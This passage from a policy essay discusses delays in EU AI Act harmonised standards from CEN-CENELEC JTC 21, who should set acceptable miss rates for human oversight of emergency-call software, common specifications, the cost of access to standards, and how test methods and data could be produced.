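In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC took exceptional measures meant to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. It allowed drafts to skip the formal vote and asked JTC 21 for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

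Together, the two measures shorten the stages at which a minority has the most influence. Human factors specialists who were not already active in JTC 21 could not join the drafting group, and a national body outvoted at the enquiry gets no second vote.

In exchange, the committee was supposed to gain speed, but the first standard completed, on quality management, saved no time. Its draft failed the enquiry in January 2026 and had to go through the formal vote that the committee had meant to skip. The working group met in London for five days in March to examine the disputed answers to comments. Going through all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each. The vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards, and the standard was published in October, almost a year after the enquiry opened and 41 months after the Commission's original request.

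The enquiry on the logging draft also opened late, on 28 May 2026 instead of 23 January, the date in the November 2025 plenary calendar. If the draft then takes as long as the quality management standard did, it will appear around May 2027, leaving the Commission about six months to assess and cite it before the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027. The oversight draft would arrive roughly two months later. A positive enquiry would shorten both timetables, but adding detail to the drafts gives reviewers more to object to.

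Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that postponing those duties only gave the EU more time, but lack of time was one of the problems in developing the standards.

### Who should decide how many errors are acceptable

Suppose an emergency service takes a million calls a year and the software proposes the wrong priority for 2% of them, or 20,000. If one in a hundred of those proposals is dangerously low, 200 patients depend on a handler noticing the error. Ten of those errors go uncorrected if the permitted miss rate is 5%, compared with four if it is 2%. Reaching 2% might take more handlers or a few more seconds on every call.

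Statisticians can work out how many planted errors it takes to tell a 5% miss rate from a 2% one, but they can't say whether six patients a year justify the cost, or whether an average of 2% is acceptable if most of the misses affect callers with a strong accent.

#### The case for experts

Engineers have made choices like this since 1985, when EU product law began to leave technical detail to standards. For example, the European lift standards require the ropes of a typical lift to withstand at least twelve times their maximum load. People still use lifts even though no parliament debated that figure.

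Experts also know what is achievable. A legislator who demanded a miss rate of 0.1% might push control rooms to abandon software that was saving lives. Experts can revise a numerical limit without amending a law.

Lifts are only partly comparable, however. A broken rope harms the manufacturer as well as the passengers, so their interests mostly align. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears the loss, and the software's maker and its customer may never find out. The people who would benefit most from a strict limit are also the least likely to be represented in the working group.

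#### The case for public authorities

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, in bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Delegating these decisions also raises a constitutional objection. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. A standards body that decides how many patients may be left with uncorrected errors seems to be exercising that kind of discretion.

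Defenders reply that standards are voluntary and that the Commission checks them before they have legal effect. The Court relied on this kind of control in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) when it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. But the Commission also maintains that it is "not empowered to interfere" with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law. That content can include a miss rate, which is a policy choice.

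The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate working conditions. This directly affects oversight, because a limit of seven alerts an hour protects patients but also limits somebody's workload.

Politicians are not obviously better than standards committees at writing detailed standards. Companies lobby them too, and a parliament that fixed override times by statute would need years to correct a mistake. A public authority should decide how much harm is tolerable, and a standards committee should decide how to measure it. EU drinking water law already works this way. The directive sets the limit for *E. coli* at zero in 100 millilitres, and an international standard, EN ISO 9308-1, describes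 how to count the bacteria.

### Common specifications

The AI Act already lets the Commission set such numbers itself. Under Article 41, it can adopt common specifications if the standards miss their deadline or do too little for fundamental rights. The Commission must consult the Act's Advisory Forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. The forum has five permanent members and 174 others from civil society, academia and industry, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Common specifications are also more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

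The time to insist on a number is before the Official Journal cites a standard covering the requirement. After that, Article 41 is no longer available, however weak the standard is. The remedy is then a formal objection by a member state or the European Parliament, after which the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission has used common specifications to set exact error rates for medical tests. Its 2022 rules for high-risk diagnostic tests require makers of first-line HIV tests to try them on at least 400 samples positive for HIV-1, the main type of the virus, and to detect every one. Detecting all 400 supports a detection rate above 99.25% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for planted errors. Officials and member states also set a limit of 0.5% on false positives among 5,000 blood donors.

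The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI, but that it might issue guidance to cover the delay and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. That is understandable, since there have been only a handful of experiments on oversight of AI, whereas HIV tests had years of comparable results. A short common specification on pass marks for emergency calls would still be less work than a complete standard.

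### Paying to read the rules

A common specification would also be free to read, because the Official Journal would publish it, while standards normally cost money. The two German drafts on logging and oversight together cost nearly €200, and a small company may need half a dozen standards.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court held that the public interest in free access to the law overrode the Commission's grounds for refusal. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only once they are cited in the Official Journal, since they have no legal effect before then.

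On that reading, the right to free access begins only after people can no longer influence the text. Some national bodies let people read drafts on screen during an enquiry, but this helps only those who know about the enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the ruling also did not settle whether the public has a similar right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

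Even if the finished European logging standard is free, readers may have to pay for the technical detail it depends on. The standard relies on ISO/IEC 24970, and the judgment doesn't clearly extend to documents that a cited standard only refers to.

Standards bodies get part of their income from selling standards, so free access would reduce their budgets. Public money could make up the loss, and it would be a small amount compared with what companies spend on complying with rules they can't easily access.

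### Other ways to produce detail

Sector committees are the natural choice for setting numerical requirements. ETSI already has a committee on emergency communications, whose members know how a busy control room works. They could agree on a priority scale or a time limit without having to make it suit unrelated uses of AI, such as exam marking. But the fewer companies in a sector, the easier it is for two or three suppliers to write the standard around their own products. The Commission would also have to request and cite any sector standard.

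Regulators can move faster by issuing guidance. The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, describes a process for testing a device with its users but leaves the number of participants to the manufacturer. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The recommendation is not binding, but it gives manufacturers a figure to plan around. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, so a test of that size is large enough for finding design faults, though far too small to prove a miss rate below 5%.

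Open technical communities are best at formats and integrity checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) makes its documents free and lets anyone join its mailing lists. In 2013 it published Certificate Transparency, a specification for public, tamper-evident logs of website certificates. The specification defines the hash calculations byte by byte, so anyone can write software to check somebody else's log. The IETF also requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a specification can reach its highest level, which exposes ambiguous wording. A group like this could settle the format of an emergency-call log in a year or two, but it would have no special insight into how many strokes a handler should be allowed to miss.

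#### NIST and AI agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines parts of these approaches. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, helps open-source communities develop agent protocols, and funds research on agent security and identity. Its early documents included a call for evidence on securing agents and a concept paper on how to identify an agent, limit its permissions and log what it does.

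This work could help with the delegated tasks that the European drafts barely mention, for example in recording who authorised a translation agent to act. It is voluntary and has no effect under the AI Act unless a cited standard adopts it. The initiative focuses on security and interoperability, so it is unlikely to produce a test of whether a tired overseer notices a mistake.

NIST's main advantage is that it employs scientists and runs laboratories. In its long-running evaluations of face recognition, companies submit their software and NIST tests it on images they have never seen. JTC 21 has nothing similar. However, NIST depends on the government of the day. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and competitiveness.

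### What detailed standards would need

The scarcest resource for writing an oversight standard is probably specialists in human factors, who know how to test people. Two or three of them, paid to work on the standard for a year, could write a usable test method. Volunteers could then spend their meetings criticising it, which takes much less time than writing one.

Test data costs more. The planted-error test described earlier uses 590 calls. If three clinicians each spend five minutes agreeing on the right priority for a call, one set takes about 150 hours. Preparing sets in all 24 official EU languages would take about 3,500 hours, or two years of one person's work. At €100,000 a year, that comes to €200,000, excluding actors' fees. This is more than half of what ETUC receives annually for all its standards work, but it is still cheap compared with having every provider build its own set.

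Somebody also has to keep the calls secret, or providers will tune their software and train their handlers on them. The AI Act requires the Commission to designate testing support structures that advise authorities, and one of these could hold the calls. It could also run the trial assessments, so JTC 21 would not have to find 200 hours of unpaid labour for each clause.

CEN and CENELEC normally review their standards at least every five years, which is far too slow to keep a list of speech recognition failures current. Each new version also needs its own enquiry and citation. JTC 21 could reduce this burden by putting the test method in the standard and keeping the test calls outside it. If three ambulance services reported that the software misunderstood people having strokes, a panel could then add slurred speech to the test within weeks.

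That panel would then control how hard the test is, so the question of who chooses its members comes up again. The panel should have to publish its members' names and employers, the reasons for each change, and the pass rates before and after.
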